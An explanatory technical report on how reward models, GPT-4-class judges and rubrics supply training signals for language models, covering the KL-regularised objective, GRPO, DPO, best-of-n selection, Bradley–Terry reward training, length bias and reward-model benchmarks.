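# Reward models and GPT-4-class judges as training signals for language models

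## How a grader's score changes a language model

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one, and repeating. Developers first train it to imitate a very large body of text (pretraining), then usually to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so the resulting model cannot separate preferred answers from poor ones.

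A further stage of fine-tuning supplies that distinction, and it needs a grader, which is anything that scores or ranks the model's answers. Some graders are reward models, networks trained on choices between pairs of answers to output one number for a prompt and response. Others are judges, language models that grade by writing a verdict. Developers often prompt a general-purpose model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 to do this, and this report calls such a model a GPT-4-class judge. A grader can also be a simple rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, or a sum of several scores. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers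 build the reward model themselves. Two teams that train the same model with different graders can therefore end up with models that behave differently.

### The training loop

In each training cycle, the policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and the grader scores them. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next cycle begins with responses from the changed policy.

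Wang and colleagues write the update to a model's parameters as a direction multiplied by a coefficient. Moving the parameters in that direction makes a given response more likely. The coefficient sets how far they move, and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. It is 1 for every token in pretraining and comes from the grader's score in reinforcement learning. This update uses only the score, even if a judge also writes out its reasons.

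The grader usually scores the response as a whole. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the score comes at the end of the completion. If a good answer opens with a needless compliment, the reward applies to the compliment too.

### The objective and its optimum

Most methods start from the same objective, which rewards a high average score and charges for moving away from the starting model:

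maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π writes, and r(x, y) is its score. The starting model is π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the responses varied.

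The objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. With the penalty written out, the objective for one prompt is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref), which equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) explains that training therefore pulls the policy towards a target distribution that the scores, the starting model and β together determine.

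Z(x) disappears when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

π\*(y₁|x) / π\*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

Suppose a policy answers a question with either a short response or a long one, each half the time, and β is 0.1. If Grader A scores the long response 0.2 higher than the short one, the odds of the long response are multiplied by exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.4, and its probability rises from 50% to 88%. If Grader B instead scores the long response 0.1 lower, the odds are multiplied by exp(−0.1/0.1), about 0.37, and the probability falls from 50% to 27%.

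The two graders would look similar on a sample of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for turning a difference in scores into a probability of preference, a grader with a gap of 0.2 chooses the long response in 55% of comparisons, and one with a gap of −0.1 chooses it in 47.5%. It would take several hundred comparisons to tell those rates apart reliably. At β = 1, the optimal policy would reproduce them, writing the long response 55% or 47.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the same odds are raised to the tenth power. At β = 0.04, the policy would write the long response 99% or 8% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues work out the case of β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. At that value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

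The difference has this effect only if it is consistent. The objective includes the average score, so random error that changes sign each time the grader scores a response cancels out. A bias towards length that recurs across prompts does not cancel out, and the policy can learn to write longer responses in general because the same parameters produce all of them.

The optimum also depends on the starting model. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer scored 0.75 and another, which the starting model produced much less often, scored 1.0. The formula predicts that the optimum switches to the rarer, better answer when β falls below about 0.13, and the simulated policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10. When two answers score the same, their relative odds at the optimum are the same as in the starting model for any β, so a grader that gives a careful answer and a careless one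 equal scores does not favour the careful one.

Real training runs do not always reach the optimum given by the closed formula. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed into giving a single answer, mostly 1, which the starting model already favoured. Unless that initial preference was overwhelming, the formula does not predict so complete a collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes the model towards a single answer and that the KL penalty only opposes this push, so developers must tune β carefully. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the qualitative prediction that, when β is small, a policy that cannot match the target exactly has an easy substitute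 in repeating one acceptable answer every time. The formula is best read as a guide to the direction and rough strength of a grader's influence.

### Reinforcement learning with group-relative advantages

The algorithm behind many of the experiments on graders is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. The advantage of response i, the quantity that steers the update, is

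Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token of the response receives this value. The algorithm also limits the credit for changing a token's probability in one round (clipping) and adds the KL penalty directly to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient (β) of 0.04.

The subtraction removes the overall level of the scores, so a generous grader and a harsh one have the same effect if they space the responses identically. The division removes the scale of the scores. If Grader A scores a group with equal numbers of long and short responses, the long ones get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, whether the gap between their scores is 0.2 or 0.02. Grader B's smaller gap produces advantages of the same size with the signs reversed. The size of the gap matters only when the responses also differ in other ways that the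 grader scores, because length then accounts for only part of the spread in scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores in effect rescales β for each prompt, so the penalty is weaker relative to the reward when the scores are closer together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting bias in tasks with right and wrong answers, where advantages are larger for questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong. For example, a correct response has an advantage of 1 when the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, but 1.73 when they are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

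*OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on the group's size, the diversity of its scores and how the standard deviation is computed. It cites a variant, Dr. GRPO, whose developers found that the original GRPO objective can itself favour longer responses. If a policy's responses get longer under GRPO, that alone is therefore weak evidence that its grader rewards length.

### Preference fine-tuning on ranked pairs

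Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no score at all, only a choice between two responses. It runs the formula for the optimum backwards. If π\* is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must equal β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one subtracts. The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for a reward model, and training consists of minimising

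−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where y_w is the response the grader ranked higher, y_l the other, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each update raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, with more force when the policy's implied ranking of the pair is wrong.

DPO uses only the ranking of the two responses, so a pair that a reward model scored 0.51 to 0.50 is the same training example as one it scored 0.9 to 0.1. The result depends on how often the grader ranks the same kind of response higher. If a grader's choices vary and favour the long response in 55% of comparisons, the DPO optimum at β = 0.1 is again 88%. But if Grader A ranks pairs by comparing its own two fixed scores, it puts the long response first every time. The loss then has no finite minimum, and the push towards length continues until training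 stops or other pairs counteract it.

In its original form, DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, often written by another model. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, instead used a grader during training. At each step the current policy writes two responses, a judge compares them in both orders to offset position bias, and a DPO update follows. On a summarisation task, the fixed-data version began to deteriorate sharply at around 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. Human raters preferred the online version's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the fixed-data version's in 8%, with the rest ties.

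The same experiments include a real example like Graders A and B. Guo and colleagues trained more policies the same way, changing only the judge's instructions from "helpful" to "helpful and short" and "helpful and very short". Average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 and 40, respectively. Human raters' quality scores fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, the last barely above the starting model's 3.19.

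*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) proposes training on a judge's numerical scores rather than reducing its judgments to binary choices, which the paper calls a bottleneck. The argument for this is strongest when the differences between scores reliably indicate how much better one response is than another.

### Best-of-n selection

The simplest use of a grader is to sample n responses, score them all and keep the highest. A developer can do this each time a user asks a question, which leaves the model unchanged, or can fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses. The choice depends only on the order of the scores. If the policy writes long and short responses equally often and the grader always scores long ones higher, best-of-4 returns a long response 94% of the time, whether the gap in scores is 0.2 or 0.002. Raising n increases the effect of the grader's bias, as lowering β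 does in the objective.

Rejection fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues describe, samples several responses and trains the model on all those with a correct final answer. If a developer replaces the correctness check with a score cut-off, such as 8 out of 10, the absolute level of the scores matters, because a lenient grader will let more responses through.

| Use of the grader | What it takes from the scores | What makes no difference |
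|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the plain objective | Size of the gap between responses to one prompt | A constant added to every score for that prompt |
| GRPO | Size of the gap relative to the group's spread | An added constant, or a change of scale |
| DPO | Which of two responses ranks higher, and how consistently | The margin |
| Best-of-n | Which response ranks highest | Any change that preserves the order |
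| Filtering by a cut-off | Whether the score passes an absolute level | Differences among the responses that pass |

### The training grader and the evaluator

Checking whether the policy improved after training also requires a grader. The training grader is a poor choice because the policy was trained to raise its score. Researchers therefore use a separate evaluator, which may be human raters, another reward model or another judge. If an experiment treats this evaluator as the truth and keeps it out of training, it is called the gold evaluator. Overoptimisation means training so far that the training grader's score keeps rising while quality, as measured by the gold evaluator, falls.

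The choice of reward model for scoring can change which method appears to win. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts against one reward model, then scored the results on new prompts with another. The starting model scored 10.94 on the training reward model, GRPO scored 14.80, and RLOO, a related algorithm, scored 15.56. The order of the two algorithms reversed on the other reward model, where GRPO scored 1.32 and RLOO 1.28, though that difference is well within the margin of error. The best variant of the team's own method, which adjusts the rewards so that several good answers remain likely, scored 15.33 on the training reward model, below RLOO, and 1.60 on the other, clearly above it. The prompts changed along with the reward model, so the change of reward model may not explain all of the reversal.

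Guo and colleagues trained on the verdicts of one Google model, PaLM 2-L, and evaluated with another, Gemini Pro, as well as human raters, to reduce the risk of crediting a policy for fitting its own judge. A separate evaluator can still share a bias with the training grader. Online DPO produced noticeably longer responses than the other methods, and both language models and people tend to favour longer responses. Guo and colleagues therefore compared summaries of similar length, and the human raters still gave those from online DPO higher scores.

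## Learned reward models and what their score measures

A scalar reward model is trained on pairs of responses in which a person, a rule or another model has marked one as better. It learns to predict those choices by giving each response a single score. How well the score measures quality depends on who or what made the choices and on which features of the text the model uses to predict them.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

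The usual training method assumes that every response has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that the recorded choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. The Bradley–Terry model turns two strengths into a probability:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A response of strength 4 therefore beats one of strength 1 in 80% of comparisons. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the training loss from this assumption. Writing each strength as p = eʳ lets the score r be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the e^r of the chosen response then gives

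P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The best-fitting scores are those that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of the whole dataset is a product over its pairs, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into something to minimise. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

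DPO's loss has the same form, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of r.

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. Training pushes the scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5, 0.12 and 0.88 in these three cases, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong influence it most.

### What the data leave open

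Suppose labellers compare responses A, B and C to one prompt. They choose A over B in 67% of comparisons, B over C in 67%, and A over C in 80%. Scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 reproduce these rates. Scores of 101.39, 100.69 and 100 work equally well, because the differences between the scores are unchanged.

The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because each pair in the data compares two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 2 and 1, and two answers to a legal question 7 and 6. Each one-point gap implies a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and the loss would be the same if the legal answers had scored −4 and −5. The score of 7 is therefore not evidence that the legal answer is better than the cooking answer that scored 2. These offsets cancel out in reinforcement learning, but a developer who keeps every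 response that scores above 5 would be selecting partly by prompt.

The gap between two responses' scores measures how reliably labellers agree on which is better, but it is a poor measure of how much better that response is. If 95% of labellers choose the response without a spelling mistake, the gap is 2.94. If only 60% choose the response that corrects a dangerous error, because the rest miss the correction, the gap is 0.41. A policy trained on these scores would get about seven times as much reward for avoiding the spelling mistake as for correcting the error.

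Lambert also describes a less common design, the outcome reward model, which developers train on single responses labelled correct or incorrect. It estimates the probability that an answer is correct, so a score is meaningful on its own. Process reward models use similar labels for each reasoning step.

### Architecture and cost

Most reward models start as ordinary language models, which compute next-token probabilities from a final hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Developers add a small linear layer that converts the hidden state into a single score instead. They usually read the score at the last token, when the network has processed the whole prompt and response.

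A reward model produces a score in one pass through the network, while a judge that explains its verdict needs a further pass for every token it writes. Using a reward model therefore saves compute in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every sampled response. However, a bare number gives developers no reasons to inspect when a score looks wrong.

### Where the preferences come from

The word "preference" covers several kinds of label. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets that were labeled in different ways. In WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, people compared the answers. For technical questions from Stack Exchange, the labels came from the number of upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote one response under normal instructions and another under instructions such as to be unhelpful, and the label was based on those instructions, without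 anyone comparing the responses.

Much of the data comes from GPT-4-class models. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) collected 63,967 prompts and sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then scored all 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given the four responses to a prompt together, along with written standards for each score, and had to provide a rationale. Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores and trained a scalar reward model, UltraRM, on the result. A version trained only on GPT-4's scores matched the preference labels in four existing datasets 66.8% of the time on average. Adding other open datasets, including human comparisons, raised this to 71.0%, but the two versions differed by only 0.1 points on WebGPT, which neither had trained on.

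GPT-4 can also influence a reward model indirectly, by labelling training data for an earlier reward model that then labels data for the new one. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) assembled 81,973 public pairs to train a widely copied series of reward models. People labelled 17% of the pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, labelled the other 73%. ArmoRM was itself trained on about 700,000 pairs, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had labelled more than half of them. For 6,709 of Skywork-Reward's human-labelled pairs, the preference was inferred from other labels. People had labelled whether a prompt was harmful and whether the response refused it, and a rule then ranked refusals higher for harmful prompts and lower for harmless ones.

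The source of the preferences and the form of the grader are therefore separate choices. A scalar model trained on UltraFeedback approximates GPT-4's judgments using less compute, but adds its own errors. Comparing it with GPT-4 as a judge mostly shows what is lost in the approximation. Comparing GPT-4 with a reward model trained on human choices changes both the source and the form, so researchers cannot attribute the result to either one. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, complains that researchers pay little attention to which automatic graders produce reward-model training data.

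Evidence on whether human or GPT-4 labels are better is mixed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with DPO on 14 preference datasets and averaged its results over a range of tests. The starting model scored 56.8. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, gave the best result, 61.0, while the best human-labelled dataset gave 58.1. These datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so AlpacaFarm, a project that released both human and GPT-4 preferences, offers a closer comparison. Its human labels gave 56.2 and its GPT-4 labels 56.9, though the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs. Human choices can also be undesirable. Training on the 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

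*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found much more value in human work. Filtering a sample of public preference pairs with language-model judgments alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by just 0.1 points. In a separate experiment, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Labels from people who also had written guidelines for each pair, search engines and help from language models added 3.2. The effort put into each label seems to have mattered more than whether a person gave it. The gain from language models may also have been small because language models had already labelled much of the public data.

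### Length and formatting

A reward model can predict many choices correctly from superficial features, of which length is the best documented. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-7B on three datasets, then trained a policy against each with PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
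| Correlation between length and reward-model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Policy's average response length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference datasets favour longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlate closely with length. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain in score remained within bands. More remained on Stack Exchange, perhaps because the starting responses were already close to the length limit, so there was less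 to gain by lengthening them.

For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained on learned rewards. Language models simulating human raters judged these comparisons and may favour longer responses. Such a preference cannot fully explain the result. The length-only policy for WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, yet it did better than picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model, which averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length evidently changed other features of the text.

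The amplification seems to happen during reward model training. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for every training pair and found that most gaps stayed close to zero. When the model did predict a clear winner, it usually chose the longer response, even when that prediction was wrong. They interpret this to mean that a small set of easy examples, in which the longer response wins, dominates training.

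Simple remedies had mixed results. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT, but left the reward model with 52.6% accuracy, close to chance. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. It worked on Stack Exchange, where the policy's responses shortened to an average of 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy's. Penalising length during PPO prevented the reward from rising at all in two of the three settings.

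Later developers have mainly changed the training data. OffsetBias, a set of about 8,500 pairs in the 2024 Skywork mixture, matches good answers with polished ones that contain specific errors. RM-Bench is a harder test of the same weakness because it varies the style of correct and incorrect responses independently. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy condition, the styles match in the normal condition, and the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted in the hard condition. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a 27-billion-parameter model from their earlier series chose correctly in 88.9% of easy cases and 42.1% of hard ones. The hard score is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so style often outweighed correctness.

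For the new series, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million. People carefully labelled a small set, and language models labelled more pairs after being shown similar human-labelled examples. The team trained a reward model on these labels, looked for its mistakes, and added more pairs that resembled them. After eight rounds, they used the resulting model and another trained only on human-checked data to filter the remaining pairs. Their 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 scored 97.0% on the easy cases and 86.5% on the hard ones. A Qwen3-based model of the same size, trained on the same data, scored only 70.1% on the hard cases, so better data does not remove the bias equally from every base model. The developers made these measurements themselves, using fixed responses rather than responses from a policy trained against the reward model.

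### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model gives any text a score, even text very unlike its training examples, and the score doesn't show when the model is extrapolating. In 2024, Liu and colleagues used ArmoRM to select data and found that it often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from the 70-billion-parameter versions. They suspected that the larger models' responses differed too much from those ArmoRM was trained on. They subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older 70-billion-parameter model, which restored the order they expected but did not fix the cause.

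Reward models also make errors on unfamiliar prompts. Ivison and colleagues trained policies for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, on three sets of prompts. Their 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on UltraFeedback, produced worse policies when the prompts came from another source, even GSM8K's own training set. With the GSM8K training prompts, the 70-billion-parameter reward models helped raise the policy's score from 46% to as much as 62%. Policy training makes such errors more likely because it changes the responses being scored and favours those the reward model overrates.

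### Larger reward models and better data

Ivison and colleagues also measured how a stronger reward model affected general training. They built four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback and the other on a larger mixture that included human labels, web votes and mathematics. They then used each reward model to train the same Tülu 2 13B policy with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

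| Reward model | Score on RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 selection | Trained policy on GSM8K | Trained policy, average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 46.0 | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

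The smallest reward model produced most of the improvement. One more than five times as large added 0.6 points to the policy's average, mainly in mathematics. The mixture made the 13B model better at picking good responses but slightly lowered the average of the policies trained with it. The ranking was different on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test graded by a language model, where the 70B mixture model produced the best policy by about 5 points.

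The choice of preference data had a much larger effect. In the DPO experiments, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across datasets. Both sets of results come from policies based on Llama 2, so the exact effect sizes may differ for other generations of models.

### Scores on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of reward models. It is a collection of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The best models soon scored about 95%. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, and that raising a score from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably improve results on other benchmarks.

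*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and in most categories the grader must find the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The Ties category contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A grader does well there if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Otherwise, a policy trained on the scores could gain more reward by favoring one correct answer, such as "red", than by avoiding wrong ones.

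| Grader | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' own, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.3 |

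The average also includes safety and staying on topic, where most of the leading graders score above 85%. They score lowest on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, which a simple program can check perfectly. An 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest average, but Gemini scored 12 points higher in mathematics. Liu and colleagues report a score of 86.5 for an experimental version of their model, which they also trained on discarded pairs with the labels reversed.

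These scores date from 2025, so they don't show how reward models compare with the general-purpose models released since. The benchmark is still in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges on it without the Ties category. Overall scores can also hide large differences between tasks. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on difficult pairs of translations. It identified the better translation in 86% of cases from English to Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but in only 59% from Chinese to English, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

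A reward model's benchmark score does not reliably predict how well it will work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse language model performance after reinforcement learning.

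## Frontier models as judges and what their verdict measures

A frontier language model can grade responses without further training. The developer writes a prompt containing grading instructions, the user's request and one or more responses, and the model replies with a verdict. Reinforcement learning needs a number and DPO needs a ranking, so the developer must decide how to convert the verdict into one or the other.

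### From a verdict to a reward

In pairwise grading, the judge sees two responses and chooses the better one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's PaLM 2 compare summaries of Reddit posts this way. Their prompt ended with "Preferred Summary=", and they read off the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order, and averaged the results. If the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label is 0.7. A reward model can train directly on that number, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard DPO would use only the fact that A won.

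In pointwise grading, the judge sees one response and scores it, often from 1 to 10. Many responses will get the same whole number, which leaves nothing to separate them. Lee and colleagues therefore used the expected score, the sum of each possible score times its probability:

s(x, y) = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

Suppose the judge gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6. Lee and colleagues' training rescales scores to run from −1 to 1, which turns these into 0.42 and 0.24. The developer can compute expected scores this way only with access to the judge's token probabilities. The expected score also hides uncertainty, because an even chance of a 2 or a 10 gives the same result as a certain 6.

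A rubric breaks the judgment into a list of criteria, usually written for one prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard version, in which each criterion has a weight and undesirable behaviour has a negative one:

reward = (sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

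The result is then limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | 5 |
| Explains the possible causes | 3 |
| Lists other symptoms to watch for | 2 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 10. A response that tells the user to call emergency services and lists other symptoms earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. One that explains the causes, lists symptoms and suggests waiting earns (3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.1.

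*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that awards points for avoiding bad behaviour and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 14. The two responses then earn 11/14 = 0.79 and 5/14 = 0.36. Under GRPO this change makes almost no difference except at the bottom of the range. Both formulas add up the same weights and differ only in offset and scale, which GRPO removes when it compares responses to the same prompt. But a response that only suggests waiting would earn −0.4 under the standard formula, and the limit raises this to 0, the same as an empty response. The variant gives the empty response 0.29 and the harmful one 0, so it still discourages the bad advice.

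Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that the usual reward for tasks with a known answer is a special case of this formula, a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer is correct. For their medical and scientific prompts, OpenAI models wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A response can therefore make up for missing one essential criterion by meeting one important and one optional criterion.

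The same thing can happen in the chest-pain example. A response that only says to call emergency services scores 0.5, as does one that explains the causes and lists symptoms without mentioning emergency services. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping the criteria, so that a response earns a group's combined weight only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. Suppose "tells the user to call emergency services" and "does not suggest waiting" form one group with a weight of 9, and the other two criteria form a group with a weight of 5. The first response then scores 9/14 = 0.64 and the second 5/14 = 0.36.

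The judge can also combine the criteria itself. Gunjal and colleagues tried giving it the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which avoids choosing numerical weights but makes the score harder to trace to particular criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats the weights and the method of combination as separate choices. Developers can set the weights by hand, learn them from preference data or adjust them during training, and can use any of these with any method of combination, though the weighted sum remains the default.

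### Ties and the choice between scores and comparisons

Yes-or-no criteria often give different responses the same total. If all the responses in a GRPO group tie, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Rubric-Arrow* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes or no with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A criterion with a 95% probability of "true" then counts for 0.9, and one with a 60% probability counts for 0.2, although both would have been a yes.

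One set of tests suggests how much ties between scores can matter. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applied them to pick the better of two responses on eight benchmarks. Average accuracy was 71.3% when the judge compared the two responses directly, but 42.1% when it scored each one separately. On some of the benchmarks, separate scoring did worse than choosing at random, which makes sense if the test counts a tie as a mistake.

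*Direct Advantage Regression* reports the opposite pattern, in which a judge's scores agreed with people more often than its pairwise choices did. The two findings are compatible if the scores in that work were fine-grained enough to avoid most ties. Together they don't support a general rule that comparisons are more accurate than scores, but they show that a developer should count ties before using separate yes-or-no verdicts as a reward.

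### Changed instructions, reference answers and reasons

A scalar reward model's scoring is fixed once its training ends. A developer who wanted it to score shorter answers higher would have to collect new labels and train it again. A developer using a judge can instead edit a sentence in the prompt, as Guo and colleagues did to make their policies' responses shorter.

The judge's prompt can also include information the policy does not have, such as a reference answer. A judge that cannot solve a physics problem may still be able to tell whether two answers match. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes using GPT-4o in this way to mark medical answers correct or incorrect. A reward model could in principle take reference answers as input too, but only if its training data included them.

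Rubrics are another way to give the judge this information. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made worse versions through controlled edits, and had judges of different sizes score both. Judges of every size ranked a larger share of pairs correctly when given a rubric for the question, and smaller judges gained most. Rubrics that a language model wrote with access to a reference answer worked better than rubrics written without one, so some of the judge's apparent skill comes from whoever supplied the reference answer.

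A judge can also give reasons for its verdict, though the reasons may be wrong. In one example from Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2 rejected a summary for stating that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, but the summary contained no such statement. A reader can spot that mistake because the judge wrote down its reason.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses access to the judge's parameters to calculate how strongly each token of the response affected the probability of the judge's verdict. It then divides the reward among the tokens in proportion to their normalised influence. A sentence that strongly influenced the verdict gets more credit than a filler phrase, whereas ordinary GRPO gives both the same. The method helps only if the judge responded to the right parts of the text, because it distributes credit just as precisely when the judge is mistaken.

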